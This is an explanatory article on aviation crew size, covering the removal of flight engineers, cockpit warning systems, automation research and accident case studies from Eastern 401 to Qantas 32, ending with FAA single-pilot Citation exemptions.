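Only Ansett, an Australian airline, kept flight engineers on its 767s. Its head, Sir Peter Abels, had made a deal to keep them, and they flew from 1983 to 1998, according to TravelUpdate's *Why did Boeing make Ansett a special version of the 767*. Hamilton says these aircraft had the original three-person configuration. TravelUpdate and the forum contributor, who give more detail, say Boeing installed the new two-person cockpit and then added an engineer's panel at the side. If they are right, Ansett had both the new warning computers and an engineer to watch alongside them. It had too few of these aircraft for their accident record to show whether the combination was safer.

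### From a sensor to a checklist

Boeing's warning system is called EICAS, short for engine indicating and crew alerting system. The Airbus equivalent is ECAM, the electronic centralised aircraft monitor. Both work in roughly the same way:

1. Sensors measure oil pressure, generator output, valve positions and so on, and send the readings to a computer.
2. The computer compares each reading with a fixed limit, or with what the pilots have selected. If a pilot closes a valve and it stays open, that counts as a fault.
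3. At critical moments, such as the take-off run, the computer holds back alerts that can wait.
4. It ranks the remaining faults by how soon the pilots need to respond, and displays a message for each.
5. The pilots silence the alarm, read the message and work through the checklist for that fault.

The 767 had three ranks of message.

| Rank | On the screen | Sound | What the pilots should do |
|---|---|---|---|
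| Warning | Red | Bell or siren | Act at once |
| Caution | Yellow, at the left margin | Beeper | Take note at once and act soon |
| Advisory | Yellow, indented by one space | None | Deal with it when there is time |

On the 757 and 767, the checklist was in a paper handbook. The Airbus A320 shows the actions on the screen, next to a diagram of the faulty system, and clears most lines when the pilots have completed them. Douglas went further with the MD-11 of 1990. When its designers knew how they wanted a pilot to respond to a fault, they had the aircraft do it automatically and notify the crew afterwards.

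The computer detects faults much better than a person looking at dials. An engineer who spends two seconds on each of 100 instruments takes more than three minutes to get back to the first one. The computer checks them all many times a minute, without the lapses that boredom causes in people.

An engineer's advantage was that he could notice a slow change before it reached any limit. Suppose an engine starts a flight with 20 litres of oil and leaks 2 litres an hour, and the alert is set at 4 litres. The other engines use half a litre an hour. If an engineer becomes suspicious once the bad engine is 3 litres below the others, then

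time to alert = (20 − 4) / 2 = 8 hours

time to suspicion = 3 / (2 − 0.5) = 2 hours

The engineer has six more hours to choose an airport or shut down the engine, provided he looks and remembers what he saw, which not every engineer did. Designers can also program a computer to look for such trends. ECAM makes some readings pulse when they leave their normal range but have not yet triggered the alert. But somebody has to decide in advance which drifts matter, whereas an engineer could become curious about anything on his panel.

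*The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology* (Curry, 1985), a NASA study of the 767's early service, describes an incident in which the autopilot changed mode without the pilots selecting it and the airspeed began to fall. No warning sounded until the wing approached its limiting angle, when, as the pilot put it, "all hell broke loose". He could think of several reasons why the airspeed indicator might be wrong, but it was right. The problem was in the flight path, not in the systems a flight engineer would have monitored, but the incident shows how long a trend can continue before it sets off an alarm.

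In another incident in Curry's study, the engines lost power in flight and the screens went blank for a time. When the screens were working, EICAS was full of messages. One crew member could pick out the only red message, which concerned cabin pressure, but he could not tell the cautions from the advisories. He also did not know whether the engines were running or just turning in the wind. He thought another crew member might have been useful, more to diagnose the problem than to carry out procedures. That is one person's opinion after a frightening flight, but although EICAS had detected the faults, two busy pilots had to work out how they were connected, which had been part of the engineer's job.

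### European unions and two-pilot Airbuses

In 1980 Europilote, a group of European pilots' unions, joined ALPA in publishing *No Compromise with Safety*. *No Compromise with Safety* argued that airliners needed three-person crews because of the workload. McLucas and colleagues noted that it was cautious about accident figures. It cited figures that favoured three-person crews but warned against using them to compare types of aircraft. It then criticised Boeing's accident study and strongly supported the United–ALPA study of the 737, which had serious problems of its own.

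Airbus had built its first airliner, the A300, for a crew of three. In 1982 the Indonesian airline Garuda began flying a version with two pilots, and the two-pilot A310 entered service in Europe the next year. Resistance lasted longest in France. Pilots and flight engineers at Air Inter, the French domestic airline, went on strike in the late 1980s over its plan to fly the A320 with two pilots, but the airline began flying it that way in 1988.

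The flight engineers at Air Inter had more to lose than the pilots, because the new cockpit had no seat for an engineer. This may explain why the engineers fought on after the US dispute was over, though it does not mean they were wrong about safety.

### The 747-400

The 747 was the hardest case for a two-person crew because it had four engines and flew for half a day at a time. Boeing cut the number of lights, gauges and switches in the cockpit from 971 on earlier versions to 365 on the 747-400, which entered service in 1989. The 747-400 could weigh about 870,000 pounds at take-off, more than ten times the weight above which the 1948 rule had required a flight engineer.

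The 747-400 had fewer gauges than earlier 747s, but its fuel and electrical systems were still complicated. Computers ran more of them and showed the pilots less. This makes an ordinary flight easier, but when something unusual fails, the pilots may have to understand equipment they can normally ignore.

The task force had accepted two-person crews for large aircraft on condition that very long flights carried relief crews, so a 747-400 crossing the Pacific might have four pilots on board, two of them resting. The extra pilots help with fatigue and can come to the cockpit in an emergency, but they don't replace an engineer who has watched the same panel since take-off.

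The last US airliner with an engineer's station was a 747-200 that Boeing finished in 1991, according to Bolt Flight's *The Final American Airliner Built For A Three-Person Cockpit*. Airlines kept flying older jets with three-person cockpits for many years.

### The safeguards expected in 1981

The most important improvement the task force had counted on was TCAS, a collision warning system that the FAA expected manufacturers to start producing by about 1985.

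TCAS sends out a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and repeated replies show how fast it is shrinking. The time left before the aircraft meet is roughly

time = distance / closing speed

Two jets 8 miles apart and closing at 960 knots will meet in 30 seconds. TCAS, the collision avoidance system, first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the time left keeps falling, it issues an instruction to climb or descend.

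After a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats by the end of 1991. It later moved the deadline to the end of 1993, by which time two-pilot 767s had been flying for 11 years. Several airlines had installed TCAS earlier to evaluate it, according to *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System*, a NASA simulator study. The study tested TCAS with pilots of the 727, which still had a flight engineer.

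Once installed, the collision avoidance system TCAS probably detected other aircraft better than the flight engineer, who had the worst view in the cockpit. It works at night and in cloud, and it calculates closing speeds, which people judge badly. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so the pilots still have to look out of the window.

The FAA acted faster on distraction. Its 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule bars crews from non-essential tasks and chat while taxiing, taking off, landing or flying below 10,000 feet other than in cruise. The rule prevented some interruptions from the airline and the cabin, but it could do little about those from cockpit equipment. Curry found that high levels of automation allowed distractions that made pilots monitor less well. Check pilots, the senior pilots who examine others, also told him that two people could get overloaded with non-flying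 duties, particularly when some equipment was out of order.

The task force had also asked the FAA to consider putting airline pilots on its certification teams. Curry's study describes a problem those pilots might have noticed. Boeing had put the spare light bulbs and circuit breakers out of the pilots' reach, because its design was supposed to make them unnecessary in flight. On one crew's final approach, both bulbs for the right main landing gear failed. The crew had to abandon the landing while the first officer left his seat to search for replacements in the dark, which a flight engineer could have done on an older airliner.

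The promised methods for workload research were a long way off. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, first met in June 1981, a week before the task force reported. The council's *Aircrew-Vehicle System Interaction* (1982) concluded that there was no organised data and no validated method for predicting how automation would affect people's performance, and therefore safety. It warned that without these, more automation might introduce new risks. The committee would be hard to accuse of bias against the manufacturers, since its members included Boeing's manager in charge of integrating the 757 and 767 cockpits and Douglas's chief human factors engineer. It asked NASA to develop the missing methods, but Boeing and the FAA did not wait for them before putting the 757 and 767 into service.

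### What pilots told NASA

NASA had doubts about automation before the task force met. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) questioned whether automating a task always made the whole system safer. Earl Wiener, a psychologist at the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry of NASA then spent years asking pilots how the new cockpits worked in practice.

Curry's study of the 767 covered three airlines. He analysed 102 questionnaires that pilots returned between February and July 1983, interviewed about 20 pilots and 8 check pilots, and watched crews from the cockpit on about 40 airline flights. The questionnaire included 36 statements for pilots to agree or disagree with.

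| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation reduces overall workload | 47% | 36% |
| Automation does not reduce overall workload, because there is more to watch | 53% | 37% |
| I am worried about sudden failures of the new devices | 27% | 64% |

More than 86 per cent of the pilots enjoyed flying the 767 more than older aircraft, and Curry found no adverse reaction to the technology. Their answers on workload gave less support to the manufacturers' 1981 argument that automation let two pilots do the work of three. Only about half thought automation had reduced their work at all, and many of the others said they now had more to watch.

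Curry also saw a few pilots switch off the autopilot when the automation did something unexpected, and fly by hand while they sorted it out. At least six other times, a pilot tried to correct the problem by selecting new modes or entering new values, which either did not help straight away or made things worse. The pilot then seemed less sure of what the aircraft was doing. A flight engineer would not necessarily have known either, since flight guidance had never been his main job.

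Wiener first studied pilots moving from older DC-9s to the DC-9-80, the aircraft at the centre of the 1981 dispute (*Human factors in cockpit automation*, 1985). He then followed 757 crews at two US airlines for three years and found that they were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage a flight (*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, 1989). In a later summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, he added that pilots spent less time looking outside near airports, where traffic is heaviest. He listed the question of two pilots or three as "still at issue", about eight years after the task force had supposedly settled it.

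Wiener's last large study, *Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999), surveyed pilots on the first day of their 757 training, again three or four months after it, and once more when they had been flying the aircraft for 12 to 14 months.

These were surveys of volunteers, and pilots cannot report mistakes they never noticed. More importantly, all the pilots surveyed flew in crews of two, so the surveys show what they thought of an automated cockpit, but not whether a third person would have made it safer.

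Simulators could have helped with that comparison. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* describes a NASA experiment in which airline crews flew the same mission in either a traditional DC-9 or its automated successor, the MD-88. The differences were small, but all of them favoured the older cockpit. This was the kind of comparison between crews that the task force had thought impractical, but both aircraft had two pilots, so it tested the effect of automation and not of crew size.

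### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make a person's job harder. She wrote mainly about people who supervise industrial plants, but her argument also applies closely to cockpits.

Designers automate the tasks they understand, often because they think people are unreliable. They leave the operator with whatever they could not automate and the job of watching the machine in case it fails. But Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch something well for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Meanwhile the operator gets less practice at the work itself, and when the machine does fail, the situation is likely to be harder than usual. The operator then has to take over with rusty skills and little idea of what has been going on.

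Alarm systems such as EICAS and ECAM can monitor the aircraft's systems. Bainbridge accepted that alarms could do this kind of monitoring, but asked who would notice when the alarm system itself was not working properly. Adding a second alarm to monitor the first would raise the same question about the second.

Her argument supports keeping an engineer who operates the systems more than one who only monitors them. Running the fuel and electrical panels gave the engineer a reason to know their condition. If people are poor at watching for rare events, a third person who does nothing else will be poor at it too. The airlines had made a similar point about boredom. Her argument also applies to the two pilots who remained. In 1981 the unions had complained that two pilots would have too much to do, but by 1994, according to FlightGlobal, a specialist in the field was suggesting that pilots' workload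 might have to go up, because they needed to act to stay aware.

In Curry's survey, 87 per cent of pilots said they flew part of every trip by hand to keep up their skills. This helps with flying, but it doesn't give them practice at diagnosing an electrical fault. They are likely to get that practice only in a simulator.

### The FAA looks again in 1996

In 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, partly because the crew and the autopilot were working against each other. The FAA then set up a team to study automated cockpits, including people from NASA and the European authorities. The team examined accident reports, confidential reports from pilots and published research, and met manufacturers, airlines and unions.

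The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) found that pilots of every aircraft type it studied had trouble tracking which mode the automation was in, and often asked why it had done something or what it would do next. The FAA team regarded these as weaknesses of the whole aviation system, not of one manufacturer or of careless pilots.

Several of its findings concerned gaps that people had pointed out in 1981. Workload was still the main human factor in the certification rules, and the team wanted regulators to also consider whether a design encouraged errors or left pilots unaware of their situation. Organisations were not sharing experience from everyday flying well, a problem that airline pilots on certification teams might have reduced. The team also told investigators to find out why crews made errors, and listed design, training, procedures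 and the airspace system as possible reasons, but it did not mention the number of people in the cockpit.

The team made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament. The team expected resistance. Writing in Flight International, Learmount highlighted the team's remark that economic pressure discourages safety changes unless they are strongly linked to an accident. That makes it difficult to restore the duty of watching once it is lost, because watching usually helps by preventing accidents.

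Ten years later the FAA and the industry began a study to update the report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). In 2013 the FAA added a certification rule, section 25.1302, which requires manufacturers to design cockpit equipment so that crews can manage the errors they are likely to make. By then two-pilot 767s had been in service for more than 30 years.

### Fewer accidents with fewer people

The FAA team acknowledged that automated airliners had generally been safer than the generation before them. Airbus's annual accident statistics, which divide jets into four generations, show a lower fatal accident rate for each new generation.

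This does not show that removing the flight engineer was harmless, because much else changed at the same time. Newer jets had more reliable engines, better maps and better warnings of high ground, and their crews had training in crew resource management. In Airbus's grouping of jets by generation, the second generation includes both the two-pilot DC-9 and the three-person 727, but the third and fourth include only two-pilot aircraft, so technology and crew size changed together.

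The combined effect is

new accident rate / old accident rate = m × k

where m is the effect of all the other changes and k is the effect of removing the third crew member. Suppose that the accident rate halves. If the other changes would have cut it by 60 per cent on their own, m is 0.4 and k is 1.25, so the smaller crew has made accidents 25 per cent more likely while flying has become much safer. If the other changes would have cut it by only 40 per cent, k is about 0.83, and the smaller crew has helped. The accident rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

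But whatever the reason for the decline in accidents, even a perfect third crew member could have saved very few passengers' lives on US airlines from February 2009 to January 2025. In that time, the airlines flew well over 100 million passenger flights, nearly all with two pilots at the controls, without a crash that killed more than one person.

That record is hard to reconcile with a prediction that "hostile" skies would overwhelm two pilots. But it does not refute ALPA's main, more modest claim that a third crew member would add a margin of safety. If that margin exists, it should be largest at airlines that have weaker training and use poorer airports, because they have more accidents for a third crew member to prevent.

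## Accidents with and without a third crew member

Accidents were too rare for accident rates to determine how much a third crew member added to safety. Investigators' reports on individual flights can at least show how an extra person watching helps or fails to help. Three well-documented accidents of the 1970s happened with a flight engineer in the crew, and three later emergencies happened on aircraft designed for two pilots.

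A third crew member watching the flight prevents an accident only if he notices that something is wrong and says so, and someone who can act listens. If any of these steps fails, the flight is no safer than it would be without him.

### Eastern 401: four people and one light bulb

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was approaching Miami when the green light that should have shown the nose wheel was locked down failed to come on. The aircraft, a large Lockheed L-1011 jet, had two pilots and a flight engineer, and an Eastern maintenance specialist was riding in the jump seat, so four people were in the cockpit. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) reconstructs the next eight minutes.

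The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain had the first officer switch on the autopilot. The first officer took out the light's cover and could not get it back in. While the captain helped him, the engineer went down to a compartment below the cockpit to look at the nose gear through a sight. The autopilot had probably been holding the altitude, but a push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control wheel could cancel the altitude hold without switching the autopilot off. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the wheel as he turned to speak to the engineer. One of the pilots later reduced power, probably because the aircraft was going a little fast, and it began to descend.

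At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it, and the engineer was still below. About a minute later, a Miami controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his screen. His equipment sometimes showed a wrong altitude for a few sweeps of the radar, so he asked only how things were "comin' along out there". The crew said they would like to turn back. Twenty seconds after that, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the Everglades seven seconds later, and 101 of the 176 people on board died. The landing gear light had failed to come on because both its bulbs had burned out.

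The NTSB blamed the crew for not monitoring the flight instruments in the last four minutes, and found that the captain had not made sure one pilot was always watching the flight. Four people were no better than two because all four were working on the same problem. The extra people may have made things worse, since each could assume somebody else was watching the altitude. Sending the engineer to look at the gear was reasonable, but it took away someone who might have heard the chime and looked at an altimeter.

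The controller did notice something, but the crew could not have known that from his question. The NTSB accepted that his job did not include warning them about the ground. But it thought everyone in the system was responsible for pointing out an apparent danger, and it asked the FAA to consider procedures for controllers who see a large change in altitude.

### Tenerife: a question the captain dismissed

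On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s, one KLM and one Pan American, were waiting to leave Tenerife in drifting low cloud. A bomb at another airport had diverted them there, and so many aircraft were parked on the taxiway that both had to taxi along the runway. The KLM aircraft reached the far end and turned round to take off while the Pan American aircraft was still on the runway ahead of it, hidden by cloud.

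FAA's study of the accident, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, includes the cockpit transcript. The KLM crew had received a clearance for their route, which was not permission to take off. While the copilot was still reading it back, the captain released the brakes. The tower told KLM to stand by for take-off just as Pan American reported that it was still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other, and the KLM crew heard a whistle that partly covered both.

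The next exchange, in which the tower asked Pan American to report when it had left the runway and Pan American agreed, came through clearly. The KLM flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain had not understood, so the engineer repeated the question. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes", and neither the engineer nor the copilot objected again. The two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later, killing 583 people.

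The engineer had drawn the right conclusion from a message that all three men could hear. According to an ALPA study quoted in *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, a Vietnamese encyclopedia article, both pilots were under heavy pressure at that moment, while the engineer had finished his busiest work and gone back to monitoring. This is good evidence for the unions' argument that a person with less to do may catch what busy pilots miss.

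But the engineer phrased his doubt as a question, which the captain could answer. "Stop, he's still on the runway" would have been harder to dismiss, but to say it the engineer would have had to contradict a very senior captain and be more certain than one overheard message justified. The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978) lists the captain's reply among four actions that together were the fundamental cause of the accident. The Spanish investigators also thought the captain's prestige might have made it hard for his colleagues to imagine him making such a mistake. The aircraft had been accelerating for about 20 seconds when the engineer spoke, so even an immediate stop might have been too late.

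### United 173: an hour of fuel

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173, a Douglas DC-8, was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a thump and the cockpit lights did not confirm that all the wheels had locked. The captain decided to circle at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing.

The aircraft had about 13,300 pounds of fuel and was burning 220 pounds a minute, according to FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*. The time available was

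13,300 / 220 ≈ 60 minutes

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) shows how the crew used it.

| Time | Fuel in pounds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17:12 | 13,300 | The captain reports a gear problem and starts to circle |
| 17:38 | 7,000 | He tells United's maintenance staff that he will wait another 15 or 20 minutes |
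| 17:49 | 5,000 | He remarks that the fuel pump lights are starting to blink |
| 17:50 | | He plans for 15 more minutes, and the engineer says that this will "really run us low on fuel" |
| 17:57 | 4,000 | He sends the engineer to see how the cabin is getting on |
| 18:02 | 3,000 | The engineer says they have "about three on the fuel and that's it" |
| 18:06 | | The first engine fails, and the captain asks why |
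| 18:15 | None | The aircraft crashes six miles from the airport |

Ten people died, including the flight engineer.

The captain had told the company that he would land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds of fuel left. This was impossible, because the plane had 5,000 pounds at 17:49 and would use about 3,500 in the next 16 minutes. When the engineer gave his warning at 18:02, the captain acknowledged it, then explained what to do if the gear collapsed on landing.

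The NTSB put most of the blame on the captain, but it also criticised the first officer and the engineer for failing either to grasp how serious the fuel shortage was or to get this across. The engineer's warning was unclear because he gave the fuel in pounds and never said how many minutes it would last. The first officer asked about the fuel several times but did not say outright that they had to land until an engine had stopped. Both had noticed that the fuel was low, but they may not have realised that the aircraft would crash at about a quarter past six.

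The crew had no good reason to wait so long. The visual indicators showed that the main wheels were locked, and United's maintenance staff had nothing more to suggest. The NTSB thought the flight could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the gear problem.

### How the accidents led to CRM

The NTSB regarded Portland as the latest example of a recurring problem in which a crew's teamwork broke down while they dealt with a fault. In June 1979 it asked the FAA to have airlines teach captains "participative management" and teach everyone else in the cockpit to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject that year, and in 1981 United became the first airline to adopt what was later called crew resource management, or CRM. Other airlines soon followed, and the FAA eventually made the training compulsory, according to its account of the accident.

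CRM is meant to strengthen the second and third links in the chain, speaking up and being heeded. Junior crew members practise saying what is wrong, what will happen and what they want the captain to do. At 17:50 the engineer of flight 173 could have said, "We have 23 minutes of fuel, and we need to turn towards the airport now." Captains practise asking for opinions and dividing up the work. The captain of flight 401 could have told the first officer to fly the aircraft and leave the light alone, which would also have helped with the first link, noticing.

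This training reached airlines just as they were giving up flight engineers, and the 1981 task force relied on it to protect cross-monitoring in two-person crews. The chance that a colleague catches a captain's error can be written as

c = n × s × h

where n is the chance that he notices it, s the chance that he speaks up once he has noticed, and h the chance that the captain then listens. Suppose that a colleague notices 60 per cent of errors. Without training he speaks up about half of them, and the captain heeds half of what he says, so he catches 15 per cent. If training raises both halves to 90 per cent, he catches 49 per cent. With colleagues who work independently, the results are as follows.

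| Crew | Errors that nobody catches, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Captain and two untrained colleagues | 72 |
| Captain and one trained colleague | 51 |
| Captain and two trained colleagues | 26 |

These invented figures show how a trained crew of two could be safer than the old crew of three, and a trained crew of three safer still. Better teamwork is therefore a good reason to expect two-pilot airliners to be safe, but it does not suggest that a third person had become useless, since the same training would have made him more useful. However, the calculation overstates the safety of larger crews because it assumes that each member watches independently, whereas the crew of flight 401 all missed the same thing.

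### Kegworth: the wrong engine

British Midland flight 92 left Heathrow for Belfast on 8 January 1989. About 13 minutes after take-off, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft, a two-pilot Boeing 737-400, began to shake, and smoke and fumes entered the cockpit. The pilots thought the right engine had failed, so they throttled it back and later shut it down. The FAA's *Boeing 737-400* notes that the shaking stopped as soon as they throttled back, which seemed to confirm their choice.

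This was a coincidence, because the pilots had switched off the automatic throttle to throttle back the right engine, and the automatic throttle had been making the damaged left engine work harder. The left engine then settled down and ran well enough until the pilots needed more power on the approach to East Midlands Airport. It failed, and the aircraft crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth, just short of the runway. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-4Y0 G-OBME, Sunday 8 January 1989* records 47 deaths among the 126 people on board.

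The pilots could have caught the mistake from their instruments. The left engine's vibration gauge had gone to its maximum, but it was small, and many pilots had learned from older aircraft not to trust such readings. The captain also began to review what the instruments had shown, but a radio message interrupted him and he did not return to the subject, according to the official British report, *Boeing 737-400, G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire on 8 January 1989* (Trimble, 1990).

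According to *Kegworth* (Calder, 2019), three of the cabin crew and many passengers saw flames coming from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. The captain had announced that the trouble was on the right, and passengers may have supposed that he knew better or had misspoken.

A flight engineer would plausibly have changed the outcome at Kegworth, though this is far from certain. This answer, like those for the next two accidents, is a judgement about what might have happened, not a finding. An engineer might not have stopped the initial mistake, which took only seconds. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400* says the combination of shaking, noise and a smell of fire was outside the pilots' training and experience. An engineer with the same training might have been just as confused. But about a quarter of an hour passed between the shutdown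 and the crash, and an engineer could have spent it looking at the engine gauges or asking the cabin crew what they had seen, while the pilots dealt with the radio and the approach.

A flight engineer would also have had to tell the two pilots that they had shut down the only good engine, and one working in 1977 might have asked them about it instead of telling them directly.

### Helios 522: a switch left on manual

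Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737-300, left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens on 14 August 2005. Ground engineers had tested the cabin pressure that morning and left the control switch on manual, so the aircraft did not pressurise automatically as it climbed. Greek investigators found that the pilots had missed the switch during their preflight preparations, again before starting the engines, and again after take-off.

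As the aircraft climbed past about 12,000 feet, a horn sounded to warn that the cabin air was getting too thin. On the ground, the same horn warned that the aircraft was not set up properly for take-off. The pilots mistook it for the take-off warning, which made no sense in the air, and kept climbing while they tried to work out the fault. They radioed the company, and a ground engineer asked whether the pressurisation panel was set to automatic. The captain replied by asking where some circuit breakers were. He was probably already short of oxygen, which impairs judgement before it causes unconsciousness. About eight minutes after the horn sounded, the pilots stopped answering. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens and circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

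This is the strongest case for a flight engineer. Setting the switch would have been his job before take-off, and when the horn sounded he would have looked straight at the right gauge on his panel. He would probably have prevented the accident, most likely before the aircraft left the ground. A third pilot without a panel, like those who rode in the jump seat of early 737s, would have been a weaker safeguard, because he would have known no more about the system than the other two and would have become short of oxygen along with them.

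The ground engineer asked the right question, as the KLM flight engineer had at Tenerife, but by then the captain was losing consciousness and could no longer act on it. CRM teaches captains to listen to their colleagues, but it can't help one who is too impaired to understand them.

A machine could also have prevented the accident more cheaply than an engineer. NASA's *Intervention Strategies*, a study of how crews manage mistakes, recommends "error-evident" displays, which make a wrong entry more obvious. Flight 522's warning horn was close to the opposite, because it had two meanings. The FAA later required separate warning lights for the two problems on older 737s. An engineer would probably have saved flight 522, but that does not make an engineer the best remedy for every 737.

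### Qantas 32: five pilots and a flood of messages

On 4 November 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Pieces of it went through the wing and cut wiring, fuel and hydraulic lines. The A380 needs two pilots, and this flight carried a third so that the pilots could rest. By chance, two more captains were also on board. One was checking the captain's performance, and the other was supervising the checker.

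The warning computer produced dozens of messages, and the pilots needed about 50 minutes to work through them. Each message came with actions that made sense for that fault alone. Someone still had to judge whether each action was wise on an aircraft with so many other faults, for example whether to move fuel through pipes that might be leaking.

The extra pilots shared the work and gave the crew more time to think. The third pilot went into the cabin to look at the wing, where another pilot, travelling as a passenger, pointed out a fuel trail on the screens showing the view from the tail camera. At Kegworth nobody had told the pilots what could be seen from the cabin. The extra captains helped with the landing calculation, which showed that the aircraft could stop with only about 100 metres of runway left. It landed just under two hours after take-off, and none of the 469 people on board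 was hurt.

A flight engineer could not have improved on that outcome, so the useful comparison is with a crew of two. Two pilots would probably have landed safely too, since the aircraft remained controllable and the captain and first officer did the flying and worked through most of the messages themselves. They would have taken longer or checked less, and the small runway margin left little room for a mistake in the calculation. The flight is also a favorable test of whether extra crew help, because the extra pilots were highly experienced captains with no other duties, and an airline could not plan to have them on board whenever an engine burst.

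### The NTSB's study of 37 accidents

Six accidents chosen because they are instructive cannot show how common these failures are. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 Through 1990*, published by the NTSB in 1994, covered 37 major accidents in which investigators had found that the crew's actions were a cause or a factor. NTSB staff reviewed the files and identified 302 errors. Of these, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error, and they occurred in 31 of the accidents, or 84 per cent.

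The review shows that these accidents usually involve monitoring failures, and that preventing those failures might have prevented many of the crashes. It doesn't show that crews fail to catch 84 per cent of errors, because it left out flights on which a warning had prevented a crash, as did the NTSB's earlier study of approach and landing accidents.

The captain was flying and the first officer monitoring in more than 80 per cent of the accidents. Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so one would expect about half. Captains may keep the difficult flights for themselves, which would explain part of the difference. But the result also fits what happened at Tenerife and Portland, where the crew members who had doubts were junior to the captain.

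The NTSB wanted crews to get more training in monitoring and challenging. This makes sense for speaking up, which people can practise, but it is less clear that training can make people much better at noticing problems. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines 737 crashed near Amsterdam after a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut the power. The captain, an instructor, had close to 11,000 hours on the type, and a third pilot was sitting in the jump seat to watch over a first officer in training. The manufacturer afterwards advised crews, in effect, to distrust the machine and watch it more closely. Dekker (2023) objected that this advice conflicted with much of the research on human performance. The advice also left in place a design in which a single failure could lead to an accident.

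### Errors caught in time

Accident reports leave out the flights on which the crew caught the problem in time, and this biases the comparison between crew sizes in both directions. The flight engineer looks ineffective in the three accidents of the 1970s because the reports on them don't cover flights on which he mentioned the fuel and the captain turned for the airport. His absence looks decisive in the Kegworth and Helios accidents because flights on which two pilots noticed a mis-set switch or identified the damaged engine by themselves are also missing. The voluntary reports in ASRS cover only some of these flights.

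Airlines could have measured what flight engineers caught by putting observers on ordinary flights to count errors and record who noticed each one and what happened next. They began doing this systematically in the 1990s, in what they called line operations safety audits. By then most new airliners had seats for two pilots and none for an engineer, so it was late to start collecting this evidence about engineers.

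The Tenerife transcript records one such rescue. About half a minute before the captain released the brakes, when he already seemed ready to go, the copilot said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance," and the captain told him to ask for one. Investigators know about this exchange only because the captain then took off without permission anyway.

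## Single-pilot Cessna Citations, allowed in 1984 and stopped in 2026

US airliners that lost their third crew member did not get one back, but in September 2026 the FAA reversed a crew reduction on a family of small business jets. For 42 years it had let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citations alone, although the jets were certified for two pilots. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended this because training providers had widely broken the exemptions' conditions and the jets had too many accidents.

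A Citation is much smaller than an airliner, with around ten seats, and its owner is often its pilot. But in this case the FAA approved a smaller crew, said it would learn from the results, and eventually looked at them, a step missing from the airliner disputes.

### Two sets of rules for nearly the same jet

US design rules put small airplanes under Part 23 and transport-category airplanes, including airliners, under Part 25. Cessna certified the first Citation, the Model 500, under Part 25 in 1971. According to the magazine Twin & Turbine, Cessna had not intended the jet to need two pilots, but FAA rules at the time required them.

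Cessna then certified nearly the same aircraft again under Part 23. The FAA approved this version, the Model 501, in January 1977. Until then, the FAA had required two pilots on jets, according to FLYING Magazine's *single pilot jets*. The Model 551, a version of the larger Model 550, followed in 1978.

| Citation | Design rules | Pilots required |
|---|---|---|
| Model 500 | Part 25 | Two |
| Model 501, the same aircraft | Part 23 | One, with the right equipment |
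| Model 550 | Part 25 | Two |
| Model 551, the same aircraft at a lower weight | Part 23 | One, with the right equipment |
| Model 560 | Part 25 | Two |

The models differed little physically. According to the New Zealand Civil Aviation Authority's *Type Acceptance Report* (2020), a mechanic could turn a 500 into a 501 by following a Cessna bulletin that amounted to changing some placards. Turning a 550 into a 551 was nearly as simple, but it also lowered the maximum weight to 12,500 pounds.

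That weight mattered because the operating rule requires a second pilot on airplanes above 12,500 pounds. The owner of a 550 could accept the lower limit and carry less fuel or fewer passengers, but the 560 had no Part 23 version. The FAA's notice puts all the exempted models above 12,500 pounds. This looks like a mistake for the Model 500, which was first certified at 10,350 pounds, according to the New Zealand regulator. The 500 needed two pilots because its type certificate required them.

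### The FAA's reasons in 1984

In 1984 the FAA gave Cessna an exemption, No. 4050, that let qualified pilots fly the Part 25 Citations alone. Some commenters on the proposal worried about safety. The FAA answered that no data specifically showed single-pilot flights in Part 23 Citations to be less safe than two-pilot flights in the Part 25 models. It also expected the exemption to give operators more flexibility, reduce their costs and produce data to help the agency decide whether to change the general rule.

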